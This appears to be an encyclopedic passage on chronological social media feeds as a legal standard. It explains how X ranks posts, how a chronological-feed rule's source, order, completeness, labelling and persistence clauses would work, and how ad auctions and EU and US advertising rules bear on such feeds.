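# Chronological feeds as a legal standard for social media platforms

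## How ranked feeds and chronological feeds work

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social media app shows its user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) normally open on a provider-ranked feed, in which the company's scoring system selects and orders the posts. A chronological feed lists posts by time of posting, newest first. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, Eckles (2021) pointed out that "reverse chronological" would be more precise, but the shorter name remains in common use.

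Some lawmakers and campaigners want laws that require platforms to offer a chronological feed or to open on one. Such a law would be an ordering rule, meaning that it would govern how a platform sorts posts but set no target for the effects of the sorting. The ranking systems it would replace are fairly complex.

### Inside a ranked feed

X is the best-documented case because the company has published much of its code, first in 2023 and several times since. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision in the 2025 version back from the finished screen through about 615,000 lines of code. Other platforms differ in detail, but X's system follows the general outline in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy commentary *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), in which a platform predicts what the user will do, scores each post, sorts the posts by score, and then adjusts the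 result.

When a user opens For You, X's main tab, the software first collects about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from other accounts, through about 35 separate sources, many of which look for posts similar to those the user has reacted to before. An unpaid post from an account the user does not follow is called a recommended post. The software removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old, so the age of a post matters even in a ranked feed.

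A machine-learning model then estimates, for every remaining post, the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions. The industry calls these measured actions engagement. In the documentation that X (2026) published with a newer version of the system, the list includes liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and lingering over a post, as well as hostile acts such as tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The model bases these estimates on the user's own history of likes, replies and shares. This is personalisation, the use of data about an individual to select or order what they see.

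The predictions have to become one number before the software can sort anything. X's formula is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … and so on for every predicted action.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish this formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be more or less accurate, from its weights, which are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. Data cannot settle what the weights should be. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Under the new weights, copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights and push a post down.

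These weights change over time and are not always public. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's unofficial reading of the code, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 in December. In the 2025 release, every weight was set to zero as a placeholder for values that X kept elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

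Ranked feeds typically use other signals alongside predicted engagement, so "ranked by engagement" is also a simplification. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking system as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of other terms. Some of those terms are quality scores, which rate a post the same way for every viewer, such as whether it is spam or informative. Most platforms give quality substantial weight, even where that reduces engagement somewhat in the short run.

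After scoring posts, X's software adjusts the scores. By default, the 2025 code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. The 2026 version lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. A safety filter removes posts that X has classed as spam, violence or gore. The software then adds advertisements, which the 2025 code places at fixed positions, and extras such as suggestions of accounts to follow. Under this design, advertisements do not compete with posts on score, so changing how the platform sorts posts would not move the advertising slots.

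The software behind a chronological feed still gathers posts, filters them and inserts advertisements, but it sorts by timestamp, without the prediction and the weighted sum. Several platforms keep a group of users on a "chronological" feed for long-term comparison, but Cunningham and colleagues report that those feeds typically retain some quality filters and variety rules.

### Three posts in two orders

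Suppose a user follows three accounts, each with one recent post, and the platform predicts only likes and comments. It gives likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 5.

| Post | Age | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| B | 5 hours | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| C | 20 hours | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Post B's score is 1 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.38. The ranked feed shows B, then C, then A. The chronological feed starts with the newest post, so it shows A, then B, then C.

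The ranked order depends heavily on the weights. If a comment counted the same as a like, the scores would be 0.11 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.20 for C, and the feed would run C, B, A, the reverse of time order. With X's 2023 weights, and comments treated as replies, it would run B, A, C. The user's behavior and the forecasts are the same in each case, and only the weight the platform gives a comment changes.

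A chronological feed has no such setting. It also can't move B up because this user is most likely to want to discuss it, or move A down if A's author posts every ten minutes.

If B had been a reply from an account the user doesn't follow, X's two default multipliers would have cut its score from 0.38 to 0.21, still just ahead of C. A feed limited to followed accounts would exclude B regardless of when it was posted.

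### Four properties of a feed

People who ask for "the chronological feed" usually mean something like early Twitter or Instagram, with a feed that appears when the app opens and shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, without relying on a profile of the user. Such a feed combines four properties, each of which can occur without the other three. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. A follow-only feed draws solely on accounts the user has chosen to follow, in any order. A non-personalised feed does not use a profile of the user. A default feed is the one a user sees without changing anything.

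A feed can be in time order and still depend on engagement ranking. Suppose a platform picks a hundred posts for a side tab by predicted engagement, mostly from strangers, and lists them newest first. A rule that covered only sorting would allow this tab, because the platform uses engagement to select the posts, not to sort them.

X's Following tab is follow-only without being chronological. It shows accounts the user follows, but X began ranking it by algorithm in November 2025, according to a report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026). The tab is not the default. Nor is it free of personalisation, at least on a literal reading, because a list of followed accounts is itself data about the user. (Anyone drafting a rule has to decide whether that reading is the intended one.)

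The other two examples are TikTok feeds. *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, from the newsletter Platformer, describes an alternative version of TikTok's main feed that the company announced in August 2023. It selects videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, and is not personalised by what the user has done in the app. The videos come largely from strangers, and the user has to switch the feed on. TikTok's ordinary For You feed is the default, but it is ranked, personalised and full of accounts the user has never followed.

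The public may be told that a law requires chronological feeds when it only requires a feed without personalisation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option not based on profiling, the term in EU law for this kind of personalisation. The requirement concerns the data used to produce the feed and does not specify the order of posts. Platformer nevertheless presented the act as a mandate for chronological feeds. In response to the act, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, added more time-ordered options, while TikTok introduced a popularity chart.

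### From time order to ranking, and partway back

Early social networks usually showed posts in chronological order, at a time when most users could read everything their contacts posted. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021. Facebook and LinkedIn also switched. The platforms did this for commercial reasons, as their own tests found that people spent more time on ranked feeds and came back more often.

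Chronological feeds survived as a setting on some platforms. Facebook had a "most recent" option by 2014, but the app returned users to the ranked feed after a while, and the company experimented with how long to wait before doing so. In 2022, after years of complaints from users, Instagram restored a chronological Following feed as an option beside the ranked default. In August 2023, days before parts of the Digital Services Act took effect, Meta said it would extend chronological options to Reels (its short videos) and to its disappearing "stories".

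Where no law requires these options, a company can change or remove them whenever it wants. X, for example, decided to rank its Following tab, which is probably a better argument for a legal rule than nostalgia for the feeds of 2012.

### The case for an ordering rule

The best-known advocate of chronological feeds is Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave internal company documents to the US Congress and the press in 2021. She had worked on ranking systems for much of her career, including the home feed at Pinterest. In her Senate testimony of 5 October 2021 (transcript by Rev, 2021), she called herself a strong proponent of chronological ranking, which she defined as "ordering by time with a little bit of spam demotion". She wanted people, not computers, to decide what users pay attention to.

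Her main argument concerned incentives. In CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), she told Senator John Thune that Facebook knew posts that provoke an extreme reaction are more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare. Ranking on those signals made money by keeping people on the platform longer. Getting more likes and comments also encouraged people to write more posts. Later that month, she told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, in *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), that Facebook would not accept sessions 1% shorter because that also meant 1% less revenue. In a chronological feed, a post does not rank higher for being likely to provoke, so a platform has no reason to tune its feed to favour such posts.

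This argument has merit, but "removes the incentive" overstates it, because a company that sells advertising still earns more when people stay longer. An ordering rule stops the company from using the position of posts in the feed to keep people there, but the company can still use other tools, such as notifications and suggested accounts. The rule also removes the ranking formula's quality terms along with its engagement terms, unless it exempts the quality terms. Haugen's own "spam demotion" is such an exemption, and it requires someone to decide what counts as spam.

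Facebook told critics that automated systems would find and remove the harmful posts that ranking might promote. Haugen replied, in an argument that gets less attention, that these systems caught only 3 to 5% of hate speech and barely existed in most of the world's languages. She told the Senate that Facebook's safety systems covered only two of Ethiopia's six languages. Sorting by time needs no classifier, works the same way in every language and does not require anyone to judge which ideas are good. I think this advantage is the hardest one for other designs to match in countries where a platform has invested little in safety.

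The other argument for chronological feeds is that anyone can understand the rule. A user can see why one post appears above another by comparing their timestamps. Haugen compared a time-ordered feed to iMessage, Apple's messaging app, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which opposes mandating such feeds, acknowledges that they are simple and familiar from email and messaging. By contrast, when Bekavac and Mayer examined X's ranking code, they found 13 places where the running system depended on something X had not released.

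Platformer objected that users have repeatedly been offered chronological feeds and mostly avoided them, though it conceded that a minority love them. Haugen expected Facebook to make a similar argument, and she partly agreed with it. She told the British committee that a time-ordered feed would be unpleasant with groups of 500,000 people "spraying content" into it. She proposed redesigning the groups, citing Discord, a chat service where conversations run in time order and people move into separate rooms when one gets crowded.

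Haugen was also lukewarm about the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill then before Congress that, by Thune's account, would let users avoid engagement-based ranking altogether. When Thune asked her about it, she said that the issue was not just giving people an option. She preferred to change Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so that Facebook would be responsible for the consequences of its ranking decisions. She thought the company would then give up engagement-based ranking voluntarily.

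## What a chronological-feed rule has to specify

In a letter to Australia's communications minister, eight Independent Members of Parliament (2025) asked for a law under which social media "defaults back to showing chronological posts from accounts a user actually follows". Most readers would understand the request, but a company that had to comply would need more detail. If a friend reposts a stranger's week-old video, the company would need to know whether the video counts as coming from a followed account, and whether to date it by the original post or the repost. It would also need to know whether its spam filter may hide posts and how long the default must last.

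A chronological-feed rule needs five clauses. The source clause limits unpaid posts to those from accounts the user follows. The order clause requires unpaid posts to appear newest first. The completeness clause requires the feed to include every eligible post from followed accounts, except on stated grounds. The labeling clause requires a label on every paid post, and the persistence clause keeps the user's choice of feed in place after the app is closed.

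Which accounts a feed draws from is easy to confuse with the order in which it shows their posts. In September 2026, the Australian government's announcement *My feed, My Way* (Albanese and Wells) offered users a default feed of the friends and creators they follow, but did not mention time order. On the same day, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan as a switch to "chronological defaults". If a rule specified only which accounts to include, a platform could still rank their posts in any order.

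### A test for the feed on the screen

The first four clauses describe what the user sees at one moment, so a drafter can write them as a formal test. Suppose the app loads a feed at time T. Let p₁ to pₙ be the posts in that feed, excluding paid items and numbered from the top. Let F be the set of accounts the user follows at time T, and let t(p) be the time the rule assigns to post p.

| Clause | The feed passes if |
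|---|---|
| Source | for every post pᵢ, the account that put it in the feed is in F |
| Order | t(pᵢ) ≥ t(pᵢ₊₁) for every i from 1 to n − 1 |
| Completeness | every post q from an account in F with t(pₙ) < t(q) ≤ T is either in the feed or missing on a ground that the rule lists |
| Paid insertions | every item that someone paid to place carries an advertising label |

Suppose a user follows Ana, Ben and Cleo and opens the app at noon. Ana posted at 11:50 and 10:40, Ben at 11:30 and Cleo at 11:10. The screen shows Ana's 11:50 post, a labelled advertisement, Cleo's post and Ana's 10:40 post. This feed passes on source, order and labelling but fails on completeness, because Ben's post is newer than the last one shown and is missing for no stated reason.

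Without the completeness clause, the rule would achieve little. A platform could use predicted engagement to pick 50 of the 300 posts that followed accounts published that day, list those newest first, and still satisfy the source and order clauses. Completeness is also the hardest clause to check, since a screenshot doesn't show what is missing.

The test has to keep T fixed while the user scrolls, or every post published in the meantime would count as missing. The rule also needs a minimum depth, perhaps a week of posts, because the test covers the feed only down to the last post displayed, and a platform could otherwise pass by ending the feed after ten posts.

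### Which account, and what time

When a friend reposts a stranger's video, it makes sense for the source clause to count the friend's account as the source. The time-ordered home timeline that X offers to software developers contains posts, reposts and replies from the accounts a user follows. If only the original author counted, users would lose the posts their friends shared from accounts they don't follow themselves.

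A chronological-feed rule has to specify whether a repost is sorted by its own time or the original's. If a friend reposts a week-old video and the platform uses the original's time, the video lands a week down the feed, where few people scroll, and reposting loses most of its point. If the platform uses the repost's time, the video appears at the top, and then appears again for each further friend who reposts it. The platform could merge the duplicates, but it would have to give the merged post a single time. If it used the latest repost, a video that some friend reposted every hour would stay near the top all day, and the feed would in effect rank posts by popularity. Using the earliest repost avoids this, but the rule must then list merged duplicates among the posts the platform may omit.

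Followed topics and groups are a harder case for the source clause. X lets users follow Topics as well as accounts, and Facebook users join groups. Users choose both, but the posts come largely from strangers, and the platform decides which posts belong to a topic. A strict clause would admit only followed accounts. The clause should also cover every unpaid item, not just posts, because feeds also contain items such as suggested accounts and the "Happening now" panel of events that X can place at the top of the timeline.

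Even an ordinary post raises the question of whose clock counts. On Bluesky, a social network on which many organisations can run their own servers and apps, the software that creates a post may give it any date. Bluesky's *Timestamps*, a guide for developers, warns that a post dated far in the future would always sort to the top. The time at which Bluesky's own servers first saw the post is harder to fake. But if that time alone counted, someone who imported ten years of posts from another network would flood followers' feeds with them. Bluesky recommends taking the earlier of the two:

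t(p) = min(time given by the author, time the server first saw the post)

Under this formula, nobody can make a post look newer than it is, but an author can still make one look older. Patreon lets creators backdate posts so that they appear in paying members' feeds in the order the creators prefer. In a feed that mixes many accounts, a backdated post could appear below posts the user has already read.

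For scheduled posts, the author's time has to mean the moment of publication, or a post written on Monday and released on Friday would appear four days down the feed. Edited posts should keep their first publication time, since otherwise an author could return to the top by making a trivial correction. According to its developer documentation, X gives each version of an edited post its own identifier and returns the latest version, so a rule that referred only to "the time of the post" would be ambiguous. The choice matters less on X, where the editing window is 30 minutes, than it would on a service that allowed edits for years.

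Applied strictly, the order clause would show a ten-part thread with its last part first. It would also separate a friend's reply from the post it answers, which is older and may come from a stranger. A drafter can avoid both results by treating a thread, or a reply and the post it answers, as one unit. A thread published all at once would be sorted by the time of its first part, and anything the author added the next day would count as a new post. A reply would be sorted by its own time, and the post it answers would appear above it as context, exempt from the source and order clauses.

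Bundles are more suspect because they can lift old posts above newer ones. Twitter did this in 2019 when it put "In case you missed it" summaries into its timeline, containing the posts it judged the user would find most interesting. A bundle complies with the order clause only if its posts would have been next to each other anyway, as with five holiday photos that a friend posted in a row.

### What the feed may leave out

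Some omissions from a chronological feed are easy to accept. The platform may have removed a post for everyone, under a court order or its own rules, or the user may have chosen not to see it by muting a word or an account.

Spam filters and safety measures are harder to specify because a chronological feed can't lower a doubtful post slightly, as a ranked feed can. Moving the post down breaks the order clause, and leaving it out makes a gap. The platform therefore has to either remove each post it would have demoted or leave it in place. That includes posts covered by the spam demotion that Haugen wanted to keep. One solution is to let the platform hide a post on listed grounds if it treats the post the same way for every follower and leaves a marker in its place. The user could then open the post if the filter had made a mistake. The marker would be a nuisance where the filter is right,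 as when a criminal takes over a friend's account and posts scams from it all afternoon.

Platforms also restrict some accounts without removing their posts, a practice often called shadowbanning. In December 2025, a fault in X Pro, X's tool for heavy users, put posts in the Following column out of time order and hid posts from shadowbanned accounts, according to Roboin Blog (2025), which covers X's software. The blog suggested a search that would list almost the same posts in time order, but the search also omitted posts from shadowbanned accounts and posts X had classed as sensitive. If the blog is right that the missing posts were a fault, X normally shows them to people who follow those accounts. A completeness clause would require platforms to do so. There is a good argument for this, since followers asked to see these posts and platforms could still keep them out of strangers' feeds.

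Sheer volume can also make a complete feed impractical. Jaz (2025), in *When Imperfect Systems are Good, Actually*, an engineer's account of Bluesky's Following feed, explains why that feed deliberately loses posts. Whenever someone posts, Bluesky writes a reference to the post into a separate list for each follower. Some users follow hundreds of thousands of accounts, and the constant writing to their lists slowed the service for tens of thousands of other people whose lists sat on the same servers. Jaz's solution was to deliver only a share of the posts to such users:

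share delivered = min(reasonable limit ÷ number of accounts followed, 1)

Jaz gives the example of a limit of 2,000, under which a user who follows 4,000 accounts gets half of those accounts' posts and one who follows 8,000 gets a quarter. Bluesky also trims old entries from everyone's list. Delivering a post from a large account took 5–10 minutes before the change and less than 10 seconds after it.

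Bluesky drops some posts at random, which would fail a strict completeness clause but doesn't favour posts that provoke. A sensible rule would allow a published limit of this kind as long as predicted engagement doesn't affect which posts are dropped. The rule would also need to allow a few minutes for delivery, because otherwise Bluesky's older, slower system would have broken the law each time a celebrity posted. Too long an allowance would let a platform hold back whatever posts it liked.

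Refreshing the feed raises a similar problem. If a chronological feed removed posts the user had already seen, as X's ranked feed does, it would fail the completeness test whenever the user returned, even though they had missed nothing. A drafter could instead require each eligible post to appear at least once over several visits. But then someone would have to decide whether a post that scrolled past in half a second counts as seen, and the platform would do the measuring. It is simpler to keep seen posts in place, add new ones above them, and let users hide what they have read. The app can mark where the user stopped.

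### Payment and persistence

The order clause does not apply to paid items, but an unlabelled advertisement counts as an unpaid post and will usually fail the source requirement. If a followed account pays to promote its own older post, the post meets the source requirement, but the payment has moved it out of chronological order, so it needs a label like any other advertisement. A brand's payment to a creator for a mention is different, because the platform has sold no position in the feed.

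Twitter's history shows why a rule needs a separate clause on persistence, meaning whether a user's choice of the chronological feed lasts from one visit to the next. Fortune (2023) recounted that Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016 and took almost two years to bring back the chronological one. In 2022 it made the algorithmic tab the default again, then reversed the change within four days. In January 2023 it began pushing the recommended feed again and stopped after two weeks. PiunikaWeb's *X feed keeps defaulting to For You instead of Following* (2025) reported that by December 2025 users of X's website were complaining that it returned them to For You whenever they refreshed the page or opened a new tab. A chronological feed existed for much of this period, but users had to keep switching back to it.

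Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promising "genuine and enduring choice" when he announced his government's plan. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) suggests a practical test: if a user switches on Friday to the feed of accounts they follow, does the app still open to that feed on Saturday? A drafter would have to extend this test to new phones, app updates, logging out, and the platform's website. The clause should also address pressure to switch back, because a platform could technically respect the choice while asking users every morning whether they want the recommended feed.

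Requiring a user's choice of feed to persist does not settle what users get before they choose. The independent members of parliament wanted the chronological feed to be the default, while the Australian government chose a notification that asks users which feed they want. In Science Media Centre's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, a collection of comments by Australian academics, Lisa Harrison of Flinders University argued that the law should specify the notification's wording, timing and design because these would determine whether users had a real choice.

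### X's Following tab

X's Following tab shows that a feed can meet one clause of a rule but not another, because it can show posts from accounts a user follows without putting them in chronological order. On 24 November 2025 a user noticed a new menu that sorted the tab by "Most recent" or "Popular", according to The Tech Outlook's *X Tests New ‘Most Recent’ and ‘Popular Posts’ Filters for Following Tab* (2025). Elon Musk, X's owner, then announced that Grok, the company's AI model, now ranked the posts of people a user follows, and that "unfiltered chronological" remained available. Social Media Today reported that X had switched the ranking on for everyone, sorting by "predicted engagement and relevance to you". X expected the change to have less effect on people who follow fewer than 200 accounts.

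On its default setting, the tab meets the requirement on source but not the one on order, and it appears to fail the one on completeness too. Roboin Blog's *Is X pruning your Following timeline?* (2026) found that "Popular" left out some posts from followed accounts and that switching to "Most recent" brought them all back.

PiunikaWeb's *X Following feed not in chronological order* (February 2026) reported that in tests of X's iPhone and Android apps, the menu for sorting the feed appeared only for accounts with a paid Premium subscription, though everyone still had it on the web. These were one outlet's checks on a handful of accounts, and X may have changed the menu since, but they suggest that the persistence clause should also require the chronological option to be free and available wherever the service is.

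X's descriptions of its feed disagree with one another, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on a platform's description of its own feed. In January 2026, X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* still described the Following tab as showing posts in reverse chronological order and as the place to find posts "not personalized for you". If Grok was sorting posts by relevance to each user, that was no longer true of the default setting. An X help page online in June 2026 states that the tab contains posts from followed accounts, but not what order they appear in. It also states that the app reopens on whichever tab the user had open last, whereas Social Media Today had reported the opposite in late 2025.

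### Apps with little to put in order

The number of posts in a chronological follow-only feed depends on how many accounts the user follows and how often those accounts post. Someone who follows 12 accounts that each post twice a week would get about three posts a day and run out of posts almost at once. Someone who follows 1,000 accounts that each post three times a day would get 3,000 posts a day. Viewing them all at five seconds each would take more than four hours, so this person would see only what was posted shortly before they opened the app.

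The gap is probably growing. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), notes that feeds now contain more recommended content in place of posts from friends and followed accounts, so many users have had less reason to build a list of accounts they follow. People can watch a short-video app like TikTok for years without following anyone. A follow-only feed is still technically possible there. TikTok said in its 2023 announcement on the Digital Services Act that its Following and Friends feeds would run in time order for users in Europe who turn personalisation off. Making one of these feeds the default would be a much bigger change, because a new user would open the app to an empty screen.

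A drafter could let the feed end with a notice that there is nothing more to see. The rule could also allow recommended posts after the last eligible post, behind a clear marker, though for the person with three posts a day this would restore the ranked feed after a few seconds of scrolling. The independent members of parliament proposed keeping a separate "discover" feed, filled with what is broadly popular rather than what the user's past behaviour predicts. That would give new users something to watch, but it would restrict personalisation without requiring time order. Agata Stepnik of the University of Sydney, another of the academics in the Science Media Centre's collection, objected to all-or-nothing choices because some people want a limited amount of recommended content alongside the accounts they follow. The source clause as written doesn't allow that mix. A rule could let users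 opt in to it, but this would make the test more complicated.

The rule must also define which parts of the platform count as the feed. Stories usually appear in a separate row above the feed, and a platform could rank that row freely unless the rule covered it. The same applies to replies under a post. According to X's help page, X may rank a reply higher if the original poster has responded to it, if the user follows the person who wrote it, or if that person pays for Premium.

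Search is the clearest candidate for an exemption, because people who search usually want the most relevant answer, and the newest post containing their words may be useless. Notifications are a strong candidate for coverage. X already sends recommended posts as push notifications, so a rule limited to the main feed would still let the company put the same posts on the user's lock screen. Autoplay, in which one video starts when another ends, amounts to a feed that shows one post at a time. If the next video comes from an account the user doesn't follow, autoplay defeats the purpose of the source clause, even though no list appears on the screen.

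A rule with all five clauses would still allow endless scrolling. *Updates to social media minimum age rules*, from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, lists endless feeds, visible like counts and disappearing stories separately from recommender systems, as features that can on their own bring a service under the country's age limit. Anyone mainly worried about the time people spend scrolling would need rules on those features too.

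### Is time order just another algorithm?

Sorting by time is an algorithm, so a law that requires it might seem to replace one algorithm with another. In terms of X's formula, a chronological feed gives each post a score equal to its timestamp. That score is not neutral, because it favors accounts that post often and posts published just before followers check their feeds.

Supporters of the rule can accept all of this and reply that the provider cannot tune a timestamp. When X cut the weight of a reply, it changed what people saw even though they had done nothing differently. Two users' chronological feeds differ because the users chose to follow different accounts. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, base a regulatory proposal on the same idea. They treat the chronological follow-only feed as the user's own baseline, and would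 let a platform rank posts as long as the result was likely to affect the user's decisions in nearly the same way as the baseline would. They acknowledge that someone who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories.

The reply holds for sorting but not for the feed as a whole. A provider can still influence what people see by deciding what counts as spam, how long a new video waits for processing, or whether ten reposts are shown as one. It can also affect which posts enter the feed by suggesting accounts to follow. How much the provider can influence the feed depends on how tightly the law defines the timestamp and which posts may be left out, so even tedious cases such as edits and duplicates matter.

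Time order may not be the only way to keep providers from selecting what users see. In September 2026, a court in Frankfurt ruled against Meta over scam content and distinguished it from services that essentially leave the selection of content to their users. The court thought that "purely chronological user feeds" would probably qualify, and named Bluesky and Mastodon as examples. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, pointed out that Bluesky has had a personalised Discover feed since 2023, along with custom feeds that other people build. Hof argued that a user who picks one of these custom feeds has also made the selection, although the court did not decide that question. A custom feed can have as many ranking weights as X's feed, but the company that runs the network doesn't set them.

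## Advertising in a chronological feed

An advertisement has no natural place in time order, because an advertiser may use the same picture for a month and pay for people to see it on particular days. If a platform sorted the ad by its creation date, the ad would sink down the feed within hours and nobody would buy the space. Most ads also come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Advertising pays for the service, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) puts TikTok's 2024 revenue at about €21 billion, the vast majority of it from ads. A chronological-feed rule therefore has to exempt paid items from its clauses on source and order, and require a label instead.

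The exemption for ads lets platforms keep ranking and personalising the paid items between time-ordered posts, unless the rule also covers how platforms choose and place ads.

### How an ad wins its place

Platforms usually auction each advertising slot as a user scrolls towards it. On Facebook, advertisers first choose who is eligible to see an ad. They can use categories such as age, gender and past actions, like liking a page, according to a company explanation quoted in Social Media Today. The eligible ads then compete. According to Meta's *Bidding Overview*, a guide for developers of advertising software, the company combines the advertiser's bid with the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as install an app, and calls the result the effective bid. Meta also scores the ad's quality, as The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook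 and Instagram* explains, so the highest bidder can lose.

Suppose a shoe shop bids $30 per sale and a games company bids $3 per installation in a simplified auction that ignores ad quality.

| User | Shoe shop: bid × probability | Games company: bid × probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays phone games | $30 × 0.001 = $0.03 | $3 × 0.02 = $0.06 | Games company |
| Has been looking at running shoes | $30 × 0.004 = $0.12 | $3 × 0.005 = $0.015 | Shoe shop |

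The ad auction's arithmetic resembles X's ranking formula, with the advertiser's bid in place of the weight. An ad that people are likely to click can win a slot with a lower bid, so advertisers are still rewarded for provoking a reaction, the incentive Haugen wanted to remove from the feed.

The platform also decides where the winning ad goes. *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a paper with authors from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, describes fixed positions as the conventional method and proposes varying ad exposure with each user's preferences. *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds* (Zhang, Sarpe and Gionis, 2025) takes the order of the unpaid posts as given and looks for the most profitable places to insert ads. In its model, an ad may only follow a post it is relevant to, and the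 user's attention fades with every item. The paper's fast method guarantees at least half the best possible reward. A platform could use a similar method in a chronological feed, for example by placing an ad for boots directly below a friend's hiking photos.

### Label, cap, ban or separate

A drafter who wants to limit this has four main options and can combine them. These options work differently for boosted posts (which the author pays the platform to show to more people), paid partnerships (in which a brand pays a creator) and promotion that the creator doesn't disclose.

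| Rule | Boosted post | Paid partnership | Undisclosed promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | The platform took the money, so it can apply the label | The platform depends on the creator to declare it | Stays unlabelled |
| Cap on the share of ads | Counts towards the cap | Counts only if the cap covers payments to creators | Escapes the cap |
| Ban on personalised ads | The platform may sell the boost but not pick viewers by profile | Still reaches the creator's followers | Still reaches the creator's followers |
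| Separate placement | The paid copy moves out, and the original stays at its own time | Moves only if the law treats it as an ad | Stays in the feed |

Labeling ads does not affect how many appear or who sees them. A cap limits the number, but it needs a unit of measurement. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) measured ads as a share of all items in a session, paid and unpaid. By that measure, ads rose from 10.3% of the Facebook feed in April 2017 to 15.2% the following winter, or from one ad per 8.7 unpaid posts to one per 5.6.

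A limit on advertising should probably apply to each user's feed, because a cap on the platform-wide average would allow large differences between users. Solarova and colleagues ran test accounts on TikTok from Germany for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. Ads bought from TikTok made up about 16% of the videos shown to an adult account interested in gaming, but under 1% for one interested in beauty. A percentage cap is awkward for short feeds, however. With a 10% cap, a person whose followed accounts publish three posts a day would see no ads, while someone whose accounts publish 3,000 could see 333. The platform would then have a new reason to keep urging the first person to follow more accounts.

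A ban on personalised ads would still allow contextual advertising, which matches an ad to the content around it. In a follow-only feed, that content depends on whom the user follows. An ad for boots placed under hiking photos matches the photos, but it also reflects the user's choice to follow the account that posted them. The rule therefore has to specify whether such an ad counts as personalised.

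Separate placement would keep ads out of the run of posts, perhaps in a block at the top or in their own panel. Google has done something similar in search. According to The Keyword, it groups paid results under one heading and lets users collapse them. Social media companies would probably resist, since ads that users can collapse are worth less to advertisers. Separate placement would also make the feed much easier to check, because every item in it would have to meet the source and order clauses.

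### What existing law requires

Under Article 3(r) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a message is an advertisement only if the platform shows it "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". Boosted posts therefore count, but paid partnerships normally don't, because the brand pays the creator rather than the platform.

For advertisements in this sense, Article 26 requires platforms to tell each user, clearly and in real time, that the item is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Platforms must also disclose the main targeting criteria and how to change them. The act bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive categories of personal data. Article 28(2) also bans showing ads based on profiling to users the platform knows with reasonable certainty are minors.

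Article 39 adds a requirement that the largest platforms keep every ad in a public, searchable database while they show it and for a year afterwards, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*. TikTok's database also lists partnerships that creators have declared, but not undeclared ones.

Article 26(2) only requires platforms to give creators a way to declare promotions and to show those declarations to other users. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports of eight large platforms on this point. Seven platforms had a button or similar tool, while X told creators to type a hashtag such as #ad. The auditors passed all eight. X's auditor recommended adding a proper label, but X declined, citing the favourable verdict. Annabell also notes that Article 26(2) doesn't require platforms to look for undeclared promotions, although hiding a promotion breaks European consumer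 law. In July 2026, 15 advocacy groups asked the EU to require platforms to label influencer marketing under its planned Digital Fairness Act, according to MLex's *EU online commerce law must force clear labeling of influencer marketing* (2026).

The United States regulates paid recommendations through general consumer-protection law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Anyone a brand pays to recommend a product must disclose the connection clearly and conspicuously. Since 2023 the FTC has explained that this means the disclosure must be "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Brands and influencers are responsible for complying. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) reports that, by early 2025, social media companies had not been held liable for undisclosed promotion and the FTC had fined no influencers and only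 one brand, the tea company Teami, which paid $1 million.

### How much promotion goes unlabelled

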